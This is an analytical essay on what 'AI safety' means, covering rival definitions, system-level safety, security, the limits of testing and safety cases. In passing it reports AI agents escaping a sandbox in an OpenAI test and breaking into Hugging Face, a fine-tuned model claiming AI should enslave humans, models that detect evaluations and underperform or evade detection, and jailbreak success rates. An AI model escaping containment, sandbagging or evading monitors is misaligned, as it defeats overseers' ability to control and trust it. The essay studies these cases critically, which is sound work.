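The best concept of AI safety depends on what people want it for, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose two tests. The concept should explain what unites the research that everyone already counts as part of the field, and it should help reduce the harms that AI causes. They think a definition affects those harms indirectly, through funders who use it to decide what to support and politicians who use it to decide whose advice to take.

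Their argument for the broad view goes roughly like this:

1. The best concept is the one that does best on both tests.
2. What unites the field's central research is the aim of reducing harm from AI. A narrower concept leaves some of that research out, and a wider one adds research with no such aim.
3. Harm will fall most if people rank projects by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and choose experts by how much they know about preventing it.
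4. The broad concept encourages people to do this, while the narrower ones lead them to pass over some projects and experts automatically.
5. So the broad concept is best.

The second step is fairly convincing. Someone who theorises about power-seeking machines and someone who builds software to detect strange inputs have little in common except the aim of preventing harm. Large and small harms also share some causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from.

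The catastrophic view can also lead to different verdicts on almost identical research. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on an existing model, but only one writes that its results will help to control future systems. On the catastrophic view, only that team has shown that its work belongs to the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as a kind of gatekeeping, because the people most likely to write such a sentence already hold the catastrophic view.

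The choice of tests is more questionable. The second test takes reducing harm as the goal, so a concept defined by reducing harm unsurprisingly does well. A third test could be whether an inspector can use the concept to decide what to check, and the broad view might fail it.

### Whether a broad field would neglect rare disasters

The third step is the weakest because people have to estimate how much harm each project would prevent, and their estimates are least reliable for rare disasters. If they knew the true amounts, ruling out some projects in advance could only make their choices worse.

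Suppose one project would fix a faulty medical program and save 100 lives. Another would reduce by one in ten million the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people, which saves 800 lives in expectation. The second project is better, but nobody can measure such a small change in risk. If reviewers count only a tenth of its value because the evidence is thin, they will credit it with 80 lives and choose the first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. They mean this as a criticism of the catastrophic view, but it also suggests that reviewers in a broad field would tend to favour present harms.

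Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose there are ten speculative projects, each of which would save 50 lives. For each project, there is a 10% chance that reviewers estimate 500 lives and a 90% chance that they estimate none. These estimates are right on average, but there is a 65% chance that at least one project scores 500 and ranks above the medical project, which would have saved twice as many people. The distraction argument could therefore be right even if nobody is biased towards catastrophes.

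In reply to the worry about rare disasters, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad field would still prioritise work on catastrophes if that work prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't, and if so, a field that favours it anyway makes people less safe.

This reply is right about a field that ranks projects correctly, but the worry is that the field will rank them incorrectly. Victims of present harms can complain and talk to journalists, while a disaster that hasn't happened has no victims yet. A funder could correct for this by reserving part of its budget for rare disasters and comparing those projects only with each other. It would give up a single ranking of all projects but could keep the broad definition of the field. Public health includes both routine vaccinations and preparations for a pandemic, and a government can give each its own budget. Harding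 and Kirk-Giannini can therefore defend the broad definition without their claim that any other way of choosing priorities is likely to prevent less harm.

Safety advocates have long had a similar fear about politics, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. They worry that everyday concerns would draw attention away from extinction risk and might push it out of legislation altogether. The article suggests that voters anxious about job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance may instead become more willing to listen to warnings about losing control of AI. That is plausible, but a poll showing that voters dislike AI doesn't show which of their worries legislators will act on.

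### How the meaning of safety has spread

People have been using the word "safety" for more and more things. Fearnley and Habli call this "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. One of Haslam's examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant intentional and repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word then spread horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as shunning a colleague or threatening someone online, and vertically, to milder behaviour such as a single unintentional act.

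Fearnley and Habli use safety science as their starting point for showing that safety has spread in the same way. Like the ISO/IEC guide, the field usually counts only harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health usually meant bodily injury or severe psychological damage, such as trauma.

Some researchers find that the concept of AI safety has been extended horizontally, mainly to systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically, to emotional wellbeing. On systemic injustice, the British government's AI Safety Institute listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the matters relevant to safety, and a discussion paper for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park included disruption to labour markets. On emotional wellbeing, researchers have proposed mental health tests for language models, and the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems that cause psychological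 harm, though it doesn't define psychological harm.

The range of harms counted as safety problems can narrow as well as widen. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that in 2025 the British government refocused its AI safety institute on national security and crime.

Which harms count as creep depends on where the history begins. If it begins with engineers who worked on aircraft and power stations, extinction is a late addition. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the catastrophic view is as old as the phrase "AI safety", and in a history of that phrase, bias is the late addition. Extinction also isn't a new kind of harm, since engineers have always tried to prevent deaths and extinction is the death of everyone. Fearnley and Habli have a better reason for calling existential risk an extension, since it also covers the loss of human agency. Traditional safety engineering didn't address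 the possibility of a future in which everyone is alive and well but machines make every important decision.

The interest in emotional wellbeing may also reflect a change in what machines do rather than a lower standard for what counts as a safety problem. Older machines rarely talked to people about their lives, as chatbots now do. If 100 million people use a chatbot and it makes one in a hundred of them a little lonelier, a million people are worse off, even though no single case would have concerned a safety engineer.

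Fearnley and Habli describe benefits and drawbacks of the spread without saying whether it is good or bad overall. One benefit is that people who manage risks consider more of what a system does, including how different risks interact. Another is that they have to be more explicit. Developers writing a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, could once assume that "harm" meant physical injury. Now they have more reason to state which harms they considered, how they reduced the risks, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

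The drawbacks include quarrels within the field and a word too broad to be useful. Fearnley and Habli quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares AI safety with the work of OSHA, the workplace regulator in the Benzene case. Albergotti asks readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs. This is a good argument for dividing up the work, but OSHA can leave discrimination at work to another US agency. A narrow meaning of "AI safety" does less damage if some other body has the money and powers to deal with the harms it leaves out.

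"Safetywashing" is a danger whether safety is defined broadly or narrowly, though writers use the word differently. Fearnley and Habli use it for presenting an improvement in a model's general abilities as progress on safety, which is easier when safety covers many kinds of good behaviour. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use it to describe developers who talk about safety while resisting effective regulation, and limiting safety to distant catastrophes makes this easier.

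### Rights, democracy and the Bletchley Declaration

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued for the wider meaning in *Science* in 2023. They wrote that people who use advanced digital technologies to gain power or money will damage human rights, social justice and democracy unless they are restrained. In a passage that Fearnley and Habli quote, they concluded that "making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too".

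In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the *Science* article as a case against a narrow technical approach. "Sociotechnical" research studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. In a report on a 2024 workshop, Stanford HAI (2024) summarises Lazar's view that setting a goal like "safety" takes an understanding of incentives and power as well as technical work. For example, engineers can reduce the errors in a program that looks for benefit fraud, but the harm from each remaining error depends on whether officials stop someone's payments before or after a person checks the case. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* similarly argues that people should negotiate safety criteria for language models in the setting where they will use the models.

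This is a strong argument for studying institutions, even for someone who cares only about deaths and injuries. It is less clearly an argument for calling damage to democracy a safety problem, since governments could protect democracy under another name. The case for using the word "safety" is much stronger if governments are likely to neglect harms that the word doesn't cover. That was a reasonable fear in 2023, when governments were organising summits and institutes around AI safety.

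John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford, complained after the Bletchley summit that its declaration had stretched "safety" beyond threats of death and injury to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", including human rights and the United Nations' development goals (University of Oxford, *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, 2023). He objected more to the use of the word than to the values. He hoped the broader meaning was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been too narrow, and suspected that "safety" might have been a politically neutral term on which rival factions could agree.

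On the same page, Brent Mittelstadt, also at Oxford, made the opposite complaint. He thought the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and had ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing systems.

The text gives more support to Mittelstadt. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists safety alongside human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as things that need attention. The governments would have had little reason to list safety separately if they thought it included all the others. The safety risks they singled out were those at the frontier of AI. Tasioulas's complaint is fairer as a description of the event, since the governments put the whole list into the main statement of a "safety" summit.

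An article in The Conversation makes the more practical criticism that the list has no structure. Its items overlap, since privacy is usually one of the human rights and ethics includes fairness. The article also raises the question of how to interpret these values and set priorities among them. For example, the list doesn't help a company decide whether to read users' private conversations to find those at risk of suicide, which would protect their lives but reduce their privacy.

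Some people who study present harms would rather not have them called safety problems. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, responds to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk". Chen fears that calling these harms safety problems will reduce demands for deeper change to paperwork, and draws a comparison with President Truman's administration, which promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence". According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, this made lawful violence by the state look legitimate, and reformers ended up modernising the police. Chen suggests that people who object to the constant surveillance of workers may likewise get only an audit of the surveillance software. One historical parallel can't show that this will happen, and an audit can also uncover the evidence for a ban. Still,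 Chen's objection means that the single field Harding and Kirk-Giannini want, with shared conferences and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, might not satisfy the people it is meant to include.

### A hiring tool, a chatbot and an escape

The table compares the three conceptions, and Fearnley and Habli's starting point, on three cases.

| Case | Broad view | Catastrophic view | Engineering view | Health, property and environment only |
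|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool marks down women | Included | Left out | Testing the tool is included, but deciding what is fair is not | Left out |
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Included | Left out | Tests and filters are included | Injury and death are included, but mild distress is not |
| An AI escapes its operators | Included | Included if it bears on future catastrophes | Containment is included, but theories about the AI's motives are not | Depends on what the AI damages |

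Engineers can test the hiring tool and find, for example, that it shortlists 20% of qualified men but only 15% of qualified women. But they can't determine by testing whether the employer should aim for equal rates, or what it should give up to reach them.

The chatbot is an awkward case for the catastrophic view. A suicide is as serious as any harm that traditional safety engineers deal with, and nobody would call a product safe if it talked its users into killing themselves. Someone who holds the catastrophic view can reasonably answer that the view describes a research field, not what makes a product safe. But then a developer can't use work in "AI safety" to show that its chatbot is safe.

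The catastrophic view needs an extra assumption even to cover the escape, which looks like the case it fits best. The Hugging Face break-in involved existing models and wasn't a catastrophe, so on this view, studying it belongs to AI safety only if the lessons carry over to more powerful systems. They probably do, at least in part. On the broad view, studying it belongs to AI safety either way, because the break-in did some harm.

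### Wrongs that are hard to state as harms

Suppose that before the employer bought its hiring tool, a manager shortlisted 20% of qualified men and 10% of qualified women. The tool still shortlists 20% of qualified men, but now 15% of qualified women. If harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the tool has harmed neither group overall, even though it still treats women unfairly.

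*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) explains cases like this with a distinction from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, while a wrong is unjust treatment. A program that recommends the best dose of radiation for a cancer patient may harm the patient's body without wronging anyone. A company that uses software to make a justified layoff may also harm the employee without wronging them. The distinction matters because people usually owe more to those they have wronged than to those they have only harmed. Critics who describe discrimination only as a "harm" may understate what the company responsible has to do about it.

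Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that some questions about AI don't fit their definition. They write that questions about power and legitimacy "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". They also leave out work on justice for people whom AI has already harmed and on how AI could help people flourish. So even their broad definition leaves out many values.

Suppose a company's AI starts setting bail in a city, though no law gives the company that power. The AI detains fewer people than the judges did, fewer of those it releases go on to commit crimes, and nobody is worse off. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) uses three questions from Lazar that help explain what is still wrong: whether the right person exercises the power, in the right way, and for the right ends. The company's ends may be good, and it may even let people appeal, but nobody gave it the right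 to decide.

Lazar argues in *Lecture I* (2024) that people who have democratically authorised a government have less of a complaint when it follows proper procedures and still makes a mistake. The company has no such authorisation, so someone it wrongly detains has a stronger complaint than someone a judge wrongly detains, even if both spend the same time in jail.

One reply is that losing a say is itself a harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) includes the loss of "appropriate political power and influence" in its list of harms. This works well for cases like election interference, where voters clearly lose something they had, but it is harder to apply to the bail system. To treat the loss as a risk, someone would have to estimate its severity, and a large enough fall in burglaries would then outweigh it. Even so, the fall in burglaries would not show that the company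 has the right to set bail.

Legitimacy can matter without being an absolute requirement. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar allows that a good enough end could make even authoritarian means permissible, all things considered. Using those means would still need to be justified, and adding up the harms wouldn't show that. The same is true when an AI developer decides for itself how much risk the public should bear. The public would have no say in that decision, even if the developer chose the same limit the public would have chosen and the expected harm was the same.

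## Whether a model can be safe apart from its use

"Safe" in "safe AI" can describe a model, a product or a deployed system. A model is a file of numbers produced by training. A product adds software around the model, such as filters, tools and user accounts. A deployed system also includes the people who run and use the product, and the procedures they follow. Many safety tests examine only the model, but harm happens in deployed systems, so it matters whether the tests' findings also hold for those systems.

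### Sound parts in an unsafe whole

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that "Safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of a valve in an industrial plant. An engineer who examines the valve can judge how reliable it is, meaning how likely it is to do what its specification requires. But examining the valve won't show whether the plant is acceptably safe, because that depends on how the valve interacts with the other parts and often on what surrounds the plant.

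Accidents can happen even when every part works. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced stray signals. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so their software shut down the engines too early and the craft crashed. Both the legs and the software performed as specified, so making either more reliable would not have helped. The designers hadn't accounted for how the two would interact.

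The same applies to people. Dulac and colleagues point out that operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring their instructions, while those at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant contributed to one by following theirs.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply these lessons to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's performance.) One of their cases is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing gave this airliner a subsystem that had worked well in a military tanker, and argued to regulators that its record there was sufficient evidence of safety. But the subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, and nobody told the pilots. Two fatal crashes followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

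The tanker's record was good, but it was evidence about one aircraft and its crews. Similarly, a model's record as a chatbot is little evidence of what it will do once a company connects it to a payment system. The Boeing case is an imperfect illustration because the subsystem had changed as well as its surroundings, so a closer look at the subsystem itself might have revealed some of the danger. Kroll and colleagues likewise see a place for testing the model itself, and consider good scores for fairness, alignment or robustness necessary, but not enough to establish safety.

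### An ordinary email used for fraud

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument about the misuse of AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, while the text itself contains nothing malicious. Stopping the model from writing phishing emails would therefore require stopping it from writing emails at all.

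Suppose 10,000 people ask a model to write an email about an urgent deadline, and ten of them are fraudsters whose requests look like everyone else's. If the model refuses half the requests, it will on average stop five fraudsters and turn away 4,995 honest users. A more intelligent model would do no better, because nothing in the requests distinguishes the two groups.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask questions about ordinary biology. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading content had 50 times as much influence on vaccine hesitancy as false content.

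Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is wrong however people use it, such as sexual images of children. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew this example because a model can't determine whether the subject consented. Many developers refuse to produce any intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile because honest users lose much less than they would if a model refused to write emails. So even the case for a blanket refusal depends partly on how people use the model.

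Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Such defences against phishing include email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff training. The two still support alignment, which has reduced harmful outputs and can hinder casual attackers.

A developer could try to give the model more context. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model would need extensive access to users' personal information to judge their intentions, which would create a new risk that someone steals the information. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) suggests verifying users instead, such as by checking their institution. A biologist at a known laboratory could then get an answer that an anonymous user couldn't. A company can also review hundreds of requests from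 one account, which reveal much more than a single request. These measures may work well, but they depend on the product's accounts and staff as well as the model.

The argument from missing context is weaker for AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an attacker who splits the work into innocent-looking steps and combines them with separate software. But an agent that researches the victim, writes the phishing email and uses the stolen password has the context of the whole attack. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, some agents noted that the activity was unethical and declined to take part. A careful attacker can still divide the work between several agents, but if one agent is given the whole job, the outcome depends a lot on whether the model tends to comply or refuse.

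### What travels with the weights

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they want the *primary* defences to be outside the model but do not call for abandoning work on models.

A stronger objection is that models are easy to copy. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set by training, so a model that can find flaws in software can do so wherever it runs. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall all the copies, and the developer's account checks and monitoring don't come with them. *AI security policy* notes that sophisticated users can turn to open models, whose behaviour is unconstrained. Developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights therefore have to consider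 what it could do in uses they can't foresee or control.

Some tendencies also stay with a model whatever it is used for. *The Conscience Fallacy* describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on a narrow set of insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious advice in reply to unrelated questions and asserted that AI should enslave humans. A company using it only to write emails would still have had a model with those tendencies. If 10,000 products rely on a model with such a flaw, fixing the model once is probably easier than adding a safeguard to each product. But the experiment also shows that good behaviour isn't permanent, since anyone who can train a model further may be able to remove it.

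Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technology. In 2024 they reported that open models added little risk when used to automate the search for software flaws, but substantial risk when used to make intimate images of people without their consent. Such findings need regular updating as models improve. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight Institute, 2026), they accept that AI might give attackers an advantage again, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. But open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Even a few months could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used the time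 to fix their software.

The July incident is harder to reconcile with another part of their case. In 2025 they argued that organisations would test an AI in less critical settings before trusting it with consequential decisions. If a robot sent to buy paperclips broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they said, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. But OpenAI's agents reached systems that nobody had trusted them with, and staff let the test continue after an alert. The incident shows that early misbehaviour won't always lead an organisation to stop a dangerous system, though one case doesn't show that organisations usually behave this way.

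"This model is safe" is an incomplete claim because it doesn't say which use it is about. A model is safe for a particular use if the risk from using it that way is no higher than the acceptable limit. We can call a model safe without naming a use only if the risk is acceptable in every use that people might plausibly make of it. This is true of a program that plays noughts and crosses, but probably not of a general assistant.

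It can be hard even to say that one model is safer than another. A model that refuses all questions about poisons is safer when the user is planning a murder, but more dangerous when the user is a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach.

Khlaaf recommends that developers define an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Without one, Khlaaf argues, nobody can properly assess the risks of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible applications. This advice is practical for a hospital buying an assistant for its nurses, but less helpful for a published model, because the developer can't make anyone keep to the intended conditions.

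### Doing what was intended

A well-aligned system can still do harm. A model that writes a persuasive phishing email does what its user wants, though not what its developer wants. Dulac and colleagues trace most software-related accidents to mistakes in the requirements. In these accidents, the software did what its programmers intended, but they had misunderstood what it needed to do in some circumstances.

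Kroll and colleagues describe a program for finding patients who needed extra medical care. It measured how ill patients were by the cost of their care. But because of inequalities in the United States, Black patients spent far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias, but they didn't see that this measure would cause it. Whether this was a failure of alignment depends on which of the developers' intentions counts. The program went by cost, as they had told it to, but it didn't do what they wanted it for, which was to find the patients in greatest need.

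A badly aligned system can also be harmless. A chess program that secretly tries to lose is misaligned, but it will do little damage if it can only move pieces on a screen. Alignment matters much more for an agent with access to the internet, because people may not be able to check each action before the agent takes it.

### Accidents and adversaries

People also often confuse safety with security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates them by intention, defining AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but easy to hack, and a medical system may keep its data secure but give biased advice.

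They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message. If noise changes the message, the recipient's own calculation will normally give a different number. This catches accidental changes, but an attacker can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To catch deliberate changes too, the sender needs a code that also depends on a secret key.

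Ordinary misuse fits this distinction poorly. A fraudster who asks a model for a polite email intends harm but doesn't attack the model or bypass its safeguards, so the harm is neither unintended nor the result of a breach. The Hugging Face incident also fits poorly, because it was a deliberate attack for Hugging Face but no person at OpenAI had intended it. Khlaaf's distinction between protecting a system's surroundings and protecting the system itself classifies both cases more easily. The fraud is a safety problem because the model's output harms someone outside the system. The break-in was a safety failure for OpenAI, whose agents did the damage, and a security failure for Hugging Face.

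The same safeguard can sometimes prevent both accidents and deliberate harm. *The Conscience Fallacy* mentions a method by William Young and Leveson in which analysts first identify unacceptable losses and then work out how to prevent them. For example, a mechanical limit on a centrifuge's speed protects it from an operator's mistake as well as from Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges by making them spin too fast. Intention still matters for estimating risk, because an attacker will look for weaknesses, even ones that would hardly ever cause an accident.

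### Secure, not safe

Shubhendra Pal Singhal, who wrote *The Conscience Fallacy*, draws the line between safety and security differently. Singhal uses a definition from computing, on which a security policy divides a system's states into permitted and forbidden ones, and a breach is any entry into a forbidden state. Safety and security then differ in three ways:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
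| Reference point | The risk that society will tolerate | A policy written by its owner |
| Scope | The whole system, including people and foreseeable misuse | The boundary set by the policy, often around one component |
| End state | Remaining risk that society tolerates, reviewed as conditions change | No natural stopping point, because attackers adapt |

A gun is secure in a locked cabinet that only its owner can open, but whether people get shot also depends on the laws, training and customs that govern gun owners.

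Singhal applies this to the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish. A framework typically names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commits the developer to safeguards once a model has them. The developer chooses the dangers, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Meta, for instance, promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but it decides what is acceptable. Singhal concludes that the frameworks make the model secure within boundaries drawn by developers, but don't make the system safe or show that the remaining risk is acceptable to society.

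The label "security" is the less convincing part of this charge. A chemical company that sets its own limit on toxic emissions may set it far too high, but most people would still call the limit a safety measure because it is meant to protect the company's neighbours. Under Lin and colleagues' distinction, a test for whether a model might escape its developer's control by itself also concerns safety, even though the developer designed the test. Safety and security also differ little in their end states, because an acceptable level of risk needs regular review and attackers can cause the harms that safety is meant to prevent. Singhal accepts that these are analytical contrasts, not fixed borders, and that engineers can secure a whole system.

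The claim that the frameworks don't establish acceptable risk is much stronger. Suppose a framework requires a model to refuse 99.9% of requests for help with a particular kind of attack, and the model just meets this standard. If 200 people each try 1,000 times, and each attempt is independent, about 200 attempts will succeed. If the company instead closes each account after five attempts, and nobody can open another, only about one attempt will succeed. The model is the same in both cases and passes the same test. How much harm each success causes also depends on things outside the company, such as whether suppliers check who is buying dangerous materials.

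A developer could reply that testing a model may be enough if the model is too weak to help with an attack, because the result holds for any use that doesn't add to the model's abilities. For more capable models, it could say that its framework also covers deployment. Singhal acknowledges that OpenAI's account from November 2026 describes safeguards at every stage from training to deployment, and that independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The developer could add that governments haven't agreed on how much AI risk to tolerate, so somebody has to set a provisional limit, and that publishing the limit allows others to object.

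These are good reasons for having a framework. Singhal agrees that models need safeguards, that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can reduce risk, and that starting with a model's capabilities is reasonable. Singhal leaves open how effective the frameworks are. The objection is to treating the developer's verdict as final when the developer's conduct also needs judging. Publishing a limit lets people criticize it, but doesn't mean the people exposed to the risk have accepted it.

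Singhal also objects to saying that a model has "gone rogue", because the phrase leaves out the people who trained it, set its limits and gave it access to tools. This is a useful warning for incident reports. An investigation of the Hugging Face break-in would need to cover OpenAI's decisions to run the test without its usual safeguards and to continue after an alert. It would also need to examine the agents themselves to explain why some took part and others declined.

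## What evidence can show that risk is low enough

A developer who says that a model is safe for a particular use is claiming that the probability of harm is below some limit. Running the model many times and counting the failures is a good way to check this when failures are fairly common. But the worst harms must be very rare for the risk to be acceptable, and a series of tests without failures is weak evidence that they are rare enough.

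### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose an AI medical assistant answers 10,000 test questions without a dangerous mistake. If it makes such a mistake with probability p on each question, and the questions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the assistant makes a dangerous mistake on no more than about 3 in 10,000 questions. For n tests without a failure, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

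A system at that bound would still fail 300 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure, or 95 years at one test per second. A developer running a thousand copies of a model could finish in five weeks, so the number of tests is less of an obstacle for software than for aircraft.

"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would get through the test without a failure less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the bound. If a hundred developers each tested a system just over the bound, about five would see no failures and might announce that their systems had passed.

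A single failure in the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000. If the developer then fixes the fault, the system has changed, so strictly the count of tests has to start again.

### Why AI strains the assumptions

The tests also have to be independent. If a tester runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, and the model responds to each scenario in much the same way every time, the 10,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 100. A hundred tests without a failure only put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate.

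Khlaaf makes a more basic objection. Parts of a machine wear out or break more or less at random, so engineers can measure how often this happens. Software fails systematically, because a flaw in the design causes the same failure whenever the right conditions occur. Khlaaf concludes that measuring the safety of software through random failures isn't feasible. This is too strong in one respect, because the situations in which people use a program can arise at random even if the program's response to each one isn't random. A random sample of real uses therefore supports a valid bound on the failure rate, as long as the uses stay the same.

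Suppose that 1% of the assistant's future questions are of a kind missing from the tests, and that it gets one in ten of these dangerously wrong. It then fails once in every 1,000 questions, more than three times the highest rate that seemed consistent with its clean test record.

Attackers make this worse because they look for the inputs that cause failures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of safety tests by an American security startup, estimates that 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra get past its safeguards. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, participants broke the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%.

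A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sorts models into three tiers by the danger of losing control of them. Even the lowest tier includes models that can tell, when prompted, that they are being evaluated, and that may underperform if instructed to. Models in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across various tests. If a model misbehaves only when it believes that nobody is testing it, even three billion clean tests would not reveal the misbehaviour.

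Finally, tests count only the failures that someone notices. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to read through other models' reasoning and actions and flag any cheating. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, 10,000 tests with nothing flagged are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 if the monitor catches every failure.

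Testing is still useful. One failure can show that a system is unsafe, and a thousand tests that resemble real use are much better than none. But developers need evidence besides a count of test results to support a claim about very rare harms.

### Arguments for safety

Engineers in other industries have the same problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that people consider an aircraft safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, not because it didn't crash during testing. Tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, are only part of the argument that it's safe.

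A safety case is a complete argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is low enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and people now write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and explains why the evidence supports each one.

For example, OpenAI could have written a safety case for its July 2026 test whose main claim was that the agents would not damage anyone else's computers. That claim might have rested on three others: that the sandbox had no way out, that monitoring would catch an escape, and that staff would then stop the test. Anyone checking the second claim would have found that the monitoring of the models' reasoning was switched off. But the flaw in the sandbox was unknown, so a reviewer could easily have accepted the first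 claim. A safety case is therefore better at exposing noticeable gaps than at revealing new hazards.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far for concentrating on tests at release. Traditional safety cases cover a system from early design to retirement. For AI, this would include training decisions, such as removing material that could help someone build a biological weapon. In one AI example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. That argument matters, since a model might do badly on a test only because the testers didn't draw out its full ability.

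A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

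Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects something similar to happen with AI. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A rule requiring such a case would therefore stop the release of every such model if auditors applied it strictly. Westover doubts they would, because the arguments will be confusing and the pressure to continue will be great. Companies might then carry on as before, with the auditors' approval. This is a good objection to relying on safety cases alone, but a written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge.

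OpenAI wants to adopt safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The paper calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

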